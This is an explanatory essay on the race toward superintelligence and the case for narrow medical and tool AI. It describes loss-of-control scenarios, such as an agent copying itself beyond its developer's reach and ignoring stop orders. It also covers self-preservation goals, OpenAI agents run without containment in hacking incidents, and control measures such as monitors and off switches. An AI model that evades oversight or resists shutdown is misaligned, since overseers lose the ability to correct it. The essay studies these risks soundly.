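# Avoiding a race to superintelligence: the case for narrow AI such as medical tools

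## What do narrow AI, superintelligence and an AI arms race mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do tasks that would otherwise take human intelligence. Some AI does a single job, such as reading mammograms, while the large language models behind chatbots do many. Several of the largest technology companies want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and American politicians often describe the effort as a race against China. Some critics of the race propose building narrower tools instead, above all for medicine. People on different sides of the debate use several of its key terms differently.

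### Narrow AI and general-purpose AI

Narrow AI is built for one task or field. An example is a program that marks suspected tumours on mammograms but cannot translate a letter or play chess. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task across many fields. For example, the same large language model can draft a contract, explain a blood test and write computer code.

Both usually run on a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turns an input into an output. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. During training, software scores the network's output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. What the network ends up able to do depends heavily on what the score rewards, as Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). (Anthony Aguirre belongs to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against building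 superintelligence.)

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example of narrow AI. Its developers trained it on protein sequences and on structures that laboratories had already worked out, and scored its predictions by how close they came to the measured structures. The model takes in a sequence and returns a three-dimensional structure. Neither its training data nor its scoring involved law or computer programming, and it has no ability in either.

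Developers of a general model start with far more varied material. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes how they first collect and filter text, images and audio from across the internet. In pre-training, they then run this material through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the score at this stage mostly measures how well the network predicts the next fragment of text. To do this one task well, the network has to pick up a good deal about many subjects, because the text includes chemistry textbooks, court rulings and computer programs.

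The result is a base model, which developers then adapt. The same costly base model can serve programmers, clerks and radiologists. Developers can train it further on data from one field; Bengio and colleagues give the example of a large collection of radiological images. They can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as the answer to a maths problem. They then add other software to build a complete system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

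A product for one job may contain a general model. A radiology assistant adapted from a language model looks narrow to the doctor who uses it, but its weights may still contain much of what the base model learned about other subjects. AlphaFold, by contrast, never learned those subjects.

The boundary between narrow and general AI is not sharp, and AlphaFold is a borderline case. Bengio and colleagues use "narrow AI" only for systems that do one specific task or a few very similar ones. They class AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to other work, such as predicting where small molecules bind to a protein. Under the looser definition above, which lets a narrow system cover a whole field, AlphaFold 3 is narrow. Anyone drafting a law that permits narrow AI and restricts the rest would have to pick one of these definitions.

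The linguist Emily Bender (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, where she argues that the term AI has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that putting protein prediction, chess programs and chatbots under one label is part of a marketing pitch. If she is right, a success for AlphaFold is weak evidence about what a chatbot company can do for medicine.

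### Agents, AGI and superintelligence

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a human approving each one. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is an example. Given a description of a fault in a program, it can search the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits is not an agent, though both may use the same model. Much of the difference is in the surrounding software and in how much the user allows the system to do.

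AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A firm could use the same system as an accountant and a patent lawyer without losing quality. Definitions differ, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans rather than typical ones. Aguirre also requires autonomy, defining AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence; his alternative, "tool AI", lacks at least one of these. These differences help explain why forecasts vary so much. Experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it is already here.

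Superintelligence, which does not exist today, would go well beyond AGI. The best chess programs beat every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligent system would have a comparable lead over humans in science, engineering, military planning and persuasion all at once.

One input to developing superintelligence is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which people in the field write as a power of ten. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running continuously for 100 days, perform roughly 10^26 operations. Proposals for limiting AI often rely on training compute because a regulator can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is an imperfect guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after pre-training and from letting models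 compute for longer while they answer, and training compute excludes the latter.

Another route is recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. This may already be happening in an early form at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In response, Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, moved their predicted dates earlier. They now expect that in 2027 a company could prefer a research team made up only of AIs to one made up of the best humans.

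Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A twofold speed-up that still involves human researchers is also some way from a process that runs by itself.

Critics worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they do not want. For example, an agent might copy itself to computers its developer can't reach and keep working after the developer orders it to stop. Bengio and colleagues count a case as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which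 developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This could happen long before anyone tries and fails to switch the system off.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) says that current systems fall short of the stricter definition. It describes growing evidence that AI systems have some of the component abilities, but says these are not enough for a loss of control. It cites the February report by Bengio and colleagues for that judgement, and models have improved a good deal since then.

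### How capable AI is in December 2026

The best public models now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person several working days, but they are weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR measures the first ability with a "50% time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. METR published an update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend is more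 certain than the exact task lengths. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Faisal also reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The best model was borderline, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly not good enough. Models also fell short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

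### What makes a competition an arms race

In an arms race, each side arms to protect itself, which makes the other side feel less safe and arm further. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can arise even when neither government wants a war. Grace, writing in *Time* in 2023, describes the classic arms race as one in which both sides spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a side that stops alone loses.

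AI could fit this pattern. If AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence, and superintelligence might let one country dominate the rest, then a rival's large data centre looks threatening even when its owners mean to use it for drug discovery. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and two of them could enter a conflict each believing it would win.

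The comparison with an ordinary arms race is also open to doubt, because one side can win an ordinary arms race, while Grace argues that the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself. In that case, a country can lose by rushing. How much this changes a government's interests depends on how likely loss of control is and how much safer a slower pace would be.

The race between companies differs from the race between states because companies compete for customers, investors and staff. In Aguirre's account, the prize is a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output, which companies would capture by automating human labour. A company that comes second loses money and perhaps its independence, but its rival's success does not threaten anyone's physical safety the way a hostile army does. Strictly speaking, this is commercial competition, not an arms race. It can still be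 dangerous, because a company that spends longer on testing releases its product later. Bengio and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for competition that leads companies to cut safety precautions step by step.

States compete over security as well as wealth. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A government can restrain a race between companies with one law that binds all those on its territory, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying it. No authority can impose a law on both the United States and China, so they would need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it.

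The two races also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues note that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. A government that accepts this view has a reason to lift rules from its AI companies, which then profit whether or not the country becomes safer.

### Four answers to the race

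Some people want to win the AI race, including President Donald Trump, who has said that whoever wins AI wins. Others, such as Grace, want to slow it by having companies and governments move cautiously and make commitments that others can observe. Aguirre and other campaigners want to stop it before it reaches AGI and superintelligence, and to build narrow AI and other tools that stay under human control. A fourth group rejects framing the debate around superintelligence. Gebru and Bender, for example, argue in *Don't Be Fooled by This Summer of AI Hype* (2026) that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from companies onto their products.

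## What is the proposal to build narrow AI instead?

The proposal is to prohibit superintelligence, at least for now, and to put the money and talent into AI that people can direct and switch off. Supporters usually call such systems "tool AI", a term that covers more than narrow AI. A general chatbot that only answers questions can count as a tool, so the proposal would leave much general-purpose AI on the market.

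### From Google Maps to a three-part test

Holden Karnofsky gave an influential early version of the idea in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who was helping run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that expected a superintelligent agent to reshape the world in pursuit of a fixed goal and wanted to make sure the goal was a good one. He thought building such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people available had checked the argument for its safety.

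Karnofsky's alternative was software like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating, from a set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the execution, and Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all the software of his time.

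This separation is still possible with language models, but a programmer can undo it by connecting a chatbot's model to a web browser and a command line. Developers also have a strong incentive to do so. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that agents would be more useful and more profitable than tools, partly because a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. In 2012, Karnofsky had already answered a version of this objection, that teams racing for power would choose agents. He said the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which meant the idea already depended on enforcement.

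Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described a different kind of limit in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and computing power. Some services would help engineers develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Together the services might do everything people want from a superintelligence, but no one system would need to have every ability or pursue a lasting goal. Drexler meant this partly as a forecast, but the leading companies instead train one general model and sell it for many jobs.

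Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a test based on three properties. Domain intelligence is how well a system performs in a field. Generality is the range of fields it can handle, and autonomy is how far it acts without human direction. Under this test, a system may have one or two of these properties, but not all three.

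Tegmark has also defined tool AI more simply as AI that people can control, and he wants developers to demonstrate this control with numbers before release, as aircraft makers do. This definition would include some systems that fail the three-property test, such as a capable, general agent with a proven off switch.

### What Aguirre would allow and what he would build

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre uses the same three properties but grades systems by how many they have. Systems with only one worry him least, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go program AlphaGo (capable). Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous, and would need serious effort to manage. He would prohibit full AGI and superintelligence, which combine all three, and take great care with anything that comes close.

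Aguirre adds that the developer of any system that acts by itself should give a guarantee, meaning a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. One way to provide this is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. When he wrote in 2025, programmers could do this for fairly short programs and simple properties. He hoped that AI able to write proofs would extend the method to much larger programs, and perhaps to AI itself.

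He would also let developers combine components into a larger system that is highly capable and highly general, as long as people can monitor how the parts work together and no single part comes near AGI. This large allowance means his proposal restricts how engineers reach broad capability more than it restricts broad capability itself.

Aguirre wants the US government to fund something like the Apollo programme instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. It would develop security mechanisms inside AI chips, methods for proving that an off switch works, and AI that rewrites existing software to be secure. It would also pay for scientific research that uses AI. In medicine, he would give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools instead of trying to replace them.

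Aguirre admits that cures would take longer to arrive this way. He also expects tool AI to bring dangers, including help with chemical weapons, impersonation, job losses and personalised manipulation. He thinks institutions can probably manage these as long as the tools stay roughly as powerful as the leading systems of 2025. The best models are now well past that point, so his reassurance does not necessarily apply to them.

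### Five systems under Tegmark's test

The test is easy to state, but it comes without thresholds. The table applies it to five kinds of system.

| System | Domain intelligence | Generality | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | High | Low | None | Passes |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High | Passes |
| Chatbot that answers medical questions | High | High in the model, lower in the product | Low | Passes until it can act |
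| AI research assistant for biologists | High | Depends on how one counts fields | Depends on its permissions | Unclear |
| Coding agent | High | Depends on how one counts fields | High | Unclear |

AlphaFold passes easily because it does nothing until a researcher gives it a protein sequence. This holds even if one accepts the argument that its 2024 version is general-purpose.

A self-driving car also passes the test because it can only drive, even though it is skilled and autonomous. It can still kill a pedestrian, but the test is meant to address loss of control over very powerful systems, so regulators would need other rules for ordinary accidents.

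The medical chatbot passes because it only answers questions. But if the company let it order blood tests and adjust a patient's medication overnight, and it ran on a general model, it would have all three properties without any retraining. A regulator would have to examine the product to notice this change, and might also have to examine the model to see how much it can do outside medicine.

The test is hard to apply to the biologists' assistant because the word "domain" is ambiguous. A cell biologist needs chemistry, statistics, programming and clear writing, and a good assistant would need them too. A regulator could reasonably count this work as one domain or as five. If the assistant can also run laboratory robots unattended, whether it passes depends on that count. The test also doesn't account for dual use, so an assistant that waits for approval at every step would pass even if it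 could help its user make a virus more dangerous.

Coding agents are the hardest case. They are skilled and work alone for long stretches, so whether they pass the test depends on whether programming counts as a single field. If it does, the test permits systems that AI companies can use to build better AI, which is the route to superintelligence that the proposal's supporters most want to block. If it doesn't, because code can control almost anything and the underlying model is general, the test prohibits a product that millions of software developers use every day. A law would have to choose one of these answers, and both are awkward for Tegmark's side.

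### Scientist AI and medical superintelligence

Two related designs try to keep very high capability while removing one of the other properties. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to remove autonomy. In February 2025, he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" in the paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One of its two main parts would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions. If someone asked whether a drug will work, the system would weigh the competing theories and give a probability.

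Chatbots learn to imitate people and to give answers that people like, and Bengio worries that this can instil goals such as self-preservation. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what it observes. It would treat a sentence on a website as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming it is true.

Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the system to help researchers and as a guardrail on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and other software would block it if the probability was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. But the paper is a research plan, and the design has the same difficulty as Karnofsky's proposal. Anyone with access to a system that answers questions very well could connect it to software that acts on the answers.

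In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, describes Microsoft's plan to build systems that concentrate on particular problems and have real limits on their autonomy. The example he cares about most is "medical superintelligence", which he expects within a few years, with expert-level diagnosis across all of medicine and strong planning and prediction in hospitals. He argues that a series of such systems would be easier to contain and align than one system that outdoes people at everything. But he also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them to learn, work and feel supported, and those uses are hard to see as a single domain.

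The medical work has produced results. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis as a panel of doctors would. Microsoft announced new findings in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) alongside a paper in *Science* on October 22. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and 22% without it. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

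All of this took place in a simulation, and the physicians worked alone, although hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. The scores therefore do not show whether patients would do better with the system. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments. The company has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes.

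MAI-DxO is also less narrow than its purpose suggests. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that Microsoft tried it with general models from several companies and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The study's data suggest that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models and some from Microsoft's method of coordinating them.

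Microsoft is also building its own general models. Its Superintelligence team develops frontier models and tunes them for particular industries, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). The company is creating a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. Suleyman rejects talk of a race to AGI, but Axios interpreted the launch of his team as an attempt to catch up in that race in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). If Microsoft reaches medical superintelligence by specialising a very capable general model, safety would depend mainly on how Microsoft and its customers limit what the system may do on its own.

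### The argument, premise by premise

The case for building tools instead of superintelligence has four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. People can have most of the benefits they want from AI without one.
3. Narrower tools can supply those benefits.
4. Governments can enforce the choice.

If all four are true, building superintelligence now means accepting a grave risk for little extra gain.

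Supporters can cite people inside the industry on the difficulty of control. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone would contain a system designed to keep getting smarter. He has a commercial reason to distinguish his product from his rivals', but the admission is still awkward because his own company has a "Superintelligence" team. Supporters also have some practical evidence. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) describes how OpenAI's experiments led to hacking attacks involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. By Newport's account, OpenAI took an ordinary kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies without proper containment. Those agents were far weaker than a superintelligence.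 Still, the incident shows that OpenAI was careless in loosening its own safeguards to do well on a hacking test, not that control is impossible.

Aguirre defends the claim about benefits partly by pointing out that waiting is reversible. If superintelligence has some unique advantage, humanity can gain it later, once the technology is safe, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. This argument is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but much less so for someone who will die in five years of a disease that faster research might have cured. The number of such people depends on what slows medical progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point to clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. To the extent that trials limit the pace of progress, a more intelligent system for discovering drugs would save fewer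 lives than its developers hope, and patients would lose less by waiting.

The evidence that narrow tools can supply the benefits is mixed. AlphaFold, a major contribution to biology, supports the claim well. MAI-DxO supports a weaker claim, because it gives useful answers in one field but improves when companies release better general models. A prohibition that stopped those models from improving would eventually slow progress in the medical tools that depend on them, while one that applied only to superintelligence would do so later or not at all. So it matters whether a supporter of the proposal means narrow AI or the wider category of tool AI.

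Enforcement is the part of the proposal with the least evidence behind it. Suleyman acknowledges a collective action problem, because developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. Aguirre relies mainly on legal liability for developers and caps on computing power. No government has yet used either to stop superintelligence. The proposal also assumes that permitted tools will not lead to the prohibited system. A ban could fail without anyone openly breaking it if companies kept improving coding agents until those agents could do most AI research.

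### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a short public statement based on part of this argument. The signatories acknowledge that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, but call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

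Both conditions must hold before anyone lifts the ban, but a government could keep it even if they were met. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how to measure public support, though opinion polls are one option. It is narrower than Aguirre's proposal, which would also prohibit AGI at roughly human level. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could build roughly human-level AGI without violating it.

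The list of signatories is unusually broad. It includes Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern neural networks, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, along with Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later added their names. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were not among the signatories at launch. The breadth of support is evidence that worry about superintelligence crosses political lines in the United States, but it is weaker evidence of agreement on policy, because people can sign a few dozen words while disagreeing about how to enforce a ban and what to build instead.

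### Critics who reject superintelligence as the frame

Some critics of the AI companies think supporters of the statement have accepted too much of the companies' story. Kapoor and colleagues call this story technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and transform society. They attribute it to many AI chief executives and, to their surprise, to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the growth of AI capabilities. They make this argument while launching STABL, a research nonprofit based on their own view.

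That view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology people adopt and shape over time, and they reject the picture of it as a separate, highly autonomous species. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so the word does not mean unimportant. In their 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects.

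Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. They argue that people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases overlook clinical trials. But they also think it is a mistake to treat trials as a fixed limit, so they ask whether researchers could do more drug testing by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently. On this view, the choice between narrow and general AI is not the main one, because a drug designed by either kind still has to get through testing.

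They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse, than critics who focus on holding back the technology. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written, though this reflects only what agents can do today. If later agents pass, it will be harder to argue for relying on slow-moving institutions, because AI could then improve much faster than institutions can adapt.

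Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, goes further, writing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is even possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. His essay mostly asserts these points rather than arguing for them. METR's later estimate of how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic has made his dismissal of recursive self-improvement harder to defend.

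Newport's case for restraint doesn't depend on his being right about this. He thinks that people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology in history will tolerate a lot of damage, and he gives the Hugging Face attacks as an example. He expects more of this "cyber mayhem" and considers it entirely avoidable.

His remedy overlaps with the proposal for narrow AI. Many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that predict protein structures, win games and drive cars, have little to do with large language models, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would leave much of the field free to advance. He would let companies keep working on language models as long as they concentrated on useful products and followed ordinary research safety rules. He doubts they will do this voluntarily, so he wants outside intervention, which he insists need not mean ceding leadership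 in AI to China.

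## Why do companies build general systems?

Companies build general systems mainly because they can sell one expensive model in many markets. A better general model also improves many products at once, and one that can write code helps the company develop its next model. Investors and scarce researchers then favour whichever company seems to be ahead. These incentives would exist even if nobody in the industry wanted superintelligence.

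### One training run, many markets

Training a model is a fixed cost, which a company pays once however many customers it has. If a hospital and a law firm use the same model, each has to cover only part of that cost, whereas a company whose model only reads mammograms has to recover all of it from radiology customers.

A general model can cost less to develop than a set of narrow models if it is used in enough fields. Suppose, using invented figures, that a general model costs $1 billion to train and $10 million to adapt to each field, while a narrow model costs $90 million per field. For 20 fields, the general model costs $1.2 billion and the narrow models cost $1.8 billion. Adapting the general model to a field costs $80 million less than building a narrow one, so the general model is cheaper overall from the 13th field onwards ($1 billion divided by $80 million is 12.5).

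The result changes if narrow models are cheap to build or if people use them heavily. In the last row of the table, customers send 100 billion queries, each costing 1.1 cents on the general model and 0.1 cents on a narrow one. The other rows leave out running costs.

| Invented case | One general model | Separate narrow models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fields | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 5 fields | $1.05 billion | $0.45 billion |
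| 20 fields, narrow models at $30 million each | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 20 fields, with 100 billion queries | $2.3 billion | $1.9 billion |

A start-up that works in only one field can build its own model for $90 million, or adapt somebody else's general model for $10 million and pay a fee. Adapting is cheaper as long as the fee stays below $80 million. This helps explain why a medical product such as Microsoft's diagnostic system runs on general models.

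The example also shows that a choice that makes sense for one company can be wasteful for an industry. If five companies each train a general model for the same 20 fields, they spend $6 billion between them, more than three times the cost of the narrow models. Each may still think the spending is worthwhile because it hopes to win most of the customers.

### Skills that carry over

General models became attractive when language turned out to be easier to learn than researchers had expected. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, discussed this with the video journalist Cleo Abram in April 2026. According to a transcript by Versolexis, he had thought AI might need up to three more breakthroughs to handle language and abstract concepts. In fact, it needed only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and some reinforcement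 learning.

Text is also plentiful, while good scientific data are often scarce. Hassabis said in an interview at Stanford that AlphaFold's developers had about 150,000 protein structures to train it on, which laboratories had taken 50 years to work out (McDowell, 2026). Few fields have a comparable collection. A language model can learn something about a field from existing writing about it, even if nobody has assembled a dataset.

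Skills a model gains in one field can be useful in others. A model that gets better at following long instructions is more useful to both accountants and programmers, and the developer doesn't need a separate research team for each. But improvements don't carry over evenly, and OpenAI's results with its own agents vary widely from task to task.

### Why coding pays twice

Coding agents bring in money from customers and speed up the work of the company that makes them. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude Code was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. A company that sells a coding agent can also give it to its own researchers, who spend much of their time writing code and running experiments.

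In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents succeed at research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

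These figures are good evidence that AI is taking over parts of AI research, but they don't directly measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents did 46% of the work instantly. The researcher would still need 54% of the original time, so the work would go at most 1.85 times as fast. Checking the agents' work would reduce this gain, while running more experiments at once could increase it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes humans as still central to AI development, and that some researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of agents a day.

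A general AI system can help write the software for its next version. Even a modest speed-up from this is valuable to a company in a close race, because the gains can compound. A company that predicts protein structures has no equivalent advantage, because its product can't write software. The company can rent a coding agent, but then part of its budget goes to a general AI company.

In June 2026, the Chinese portal Ifeng (2026) reported that Hassabis doubts models can reach AGI by improving themselves through text and code alone, because he believes intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world. Google was also investing heavily in video models, so his argument suited its strategy.

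Even people who fear the process are taking part in it. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote about the growing dangers and called on companies to slow down.

### Money and researchers follow the apparent leader

General AI companies attract far more money than medical ones. On March 31, 2025, Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet company that uses AI to design drugs, announced its first outside funding round, worth $600 million. On the same day, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion, about 67 times as much.

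Spending on general AI has grown since then. Alphabet's capital spending has reached nearly $200 billion a year, most of it for AI, according to Huxiu's *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026). At that rate, Alphabet takes little more than a day to spend what Isomorphic raised. Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. He cited a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027.

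The comparison is inexact because Alphabet's figure covers data centres that also serve its cloud customers, some of whom do medical research, and because a drug company needs fewer chips than a company that trains language models. But the gap is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain most of it.

Companies probably build general systems partly because they can earn money sooner. A coding agent can bring in revenue within months of its release. Drug development takes longer. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Isomorphic hoped to start its first clinical trials by the end of 2026. Most drugs that enter trials fail. An investor who wants revenue soon has good reason to prefer the coding agent, even if a drug would do more for human welfare.

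Investors may also be paying for the promise of AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, argues that this promise is central to those companies' pitch to investors. A company can use a distant goal with no agreed definition to justify spending that its present products could not. The institute adds that warnings about extinction have a similar effect because they make AI seem extremely powerful. The 2026 coding results weaken the institute's claim that today's models are shallow, but investors can still be paying too much for a technology that works.

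Companies can't tell the same kind of story about narrow systems. TIME wrote in 2025 that people in the AI world saw AlphaFold as "almost hopelessly narrow", despite its Nobel Prize, because it could model proteins and not much else.

Leading researchers are scarce, and their moves affect how investors value a company. Ifeng reported that Google's shares fell by almost 7% on one day in June 2026, after rivals hired away John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Share prices move for many reasons, but a company that fears this reaction will want to keep its researchers at the front of the most prestigious race. A large budget helps, because it lets them run experiments they couldn't afford elsewhere.

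### Why companies turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition will push companies from tools to agents. The economic part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If half of the delay comes from a person checking a trading program's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the software improves, the company gains more by removing the person.

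Gwern's historical example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, the programs were so strong that opponents increasingly won by exploiting the humans' mistakes, including misclicks. People also usually want a result more than advice. For example, a driver who asks for directions wants to arrive and would rather not drive.

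Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study and how long to work on a problem should learn more than one limited to a fixed dataset. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. In principle, an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions.

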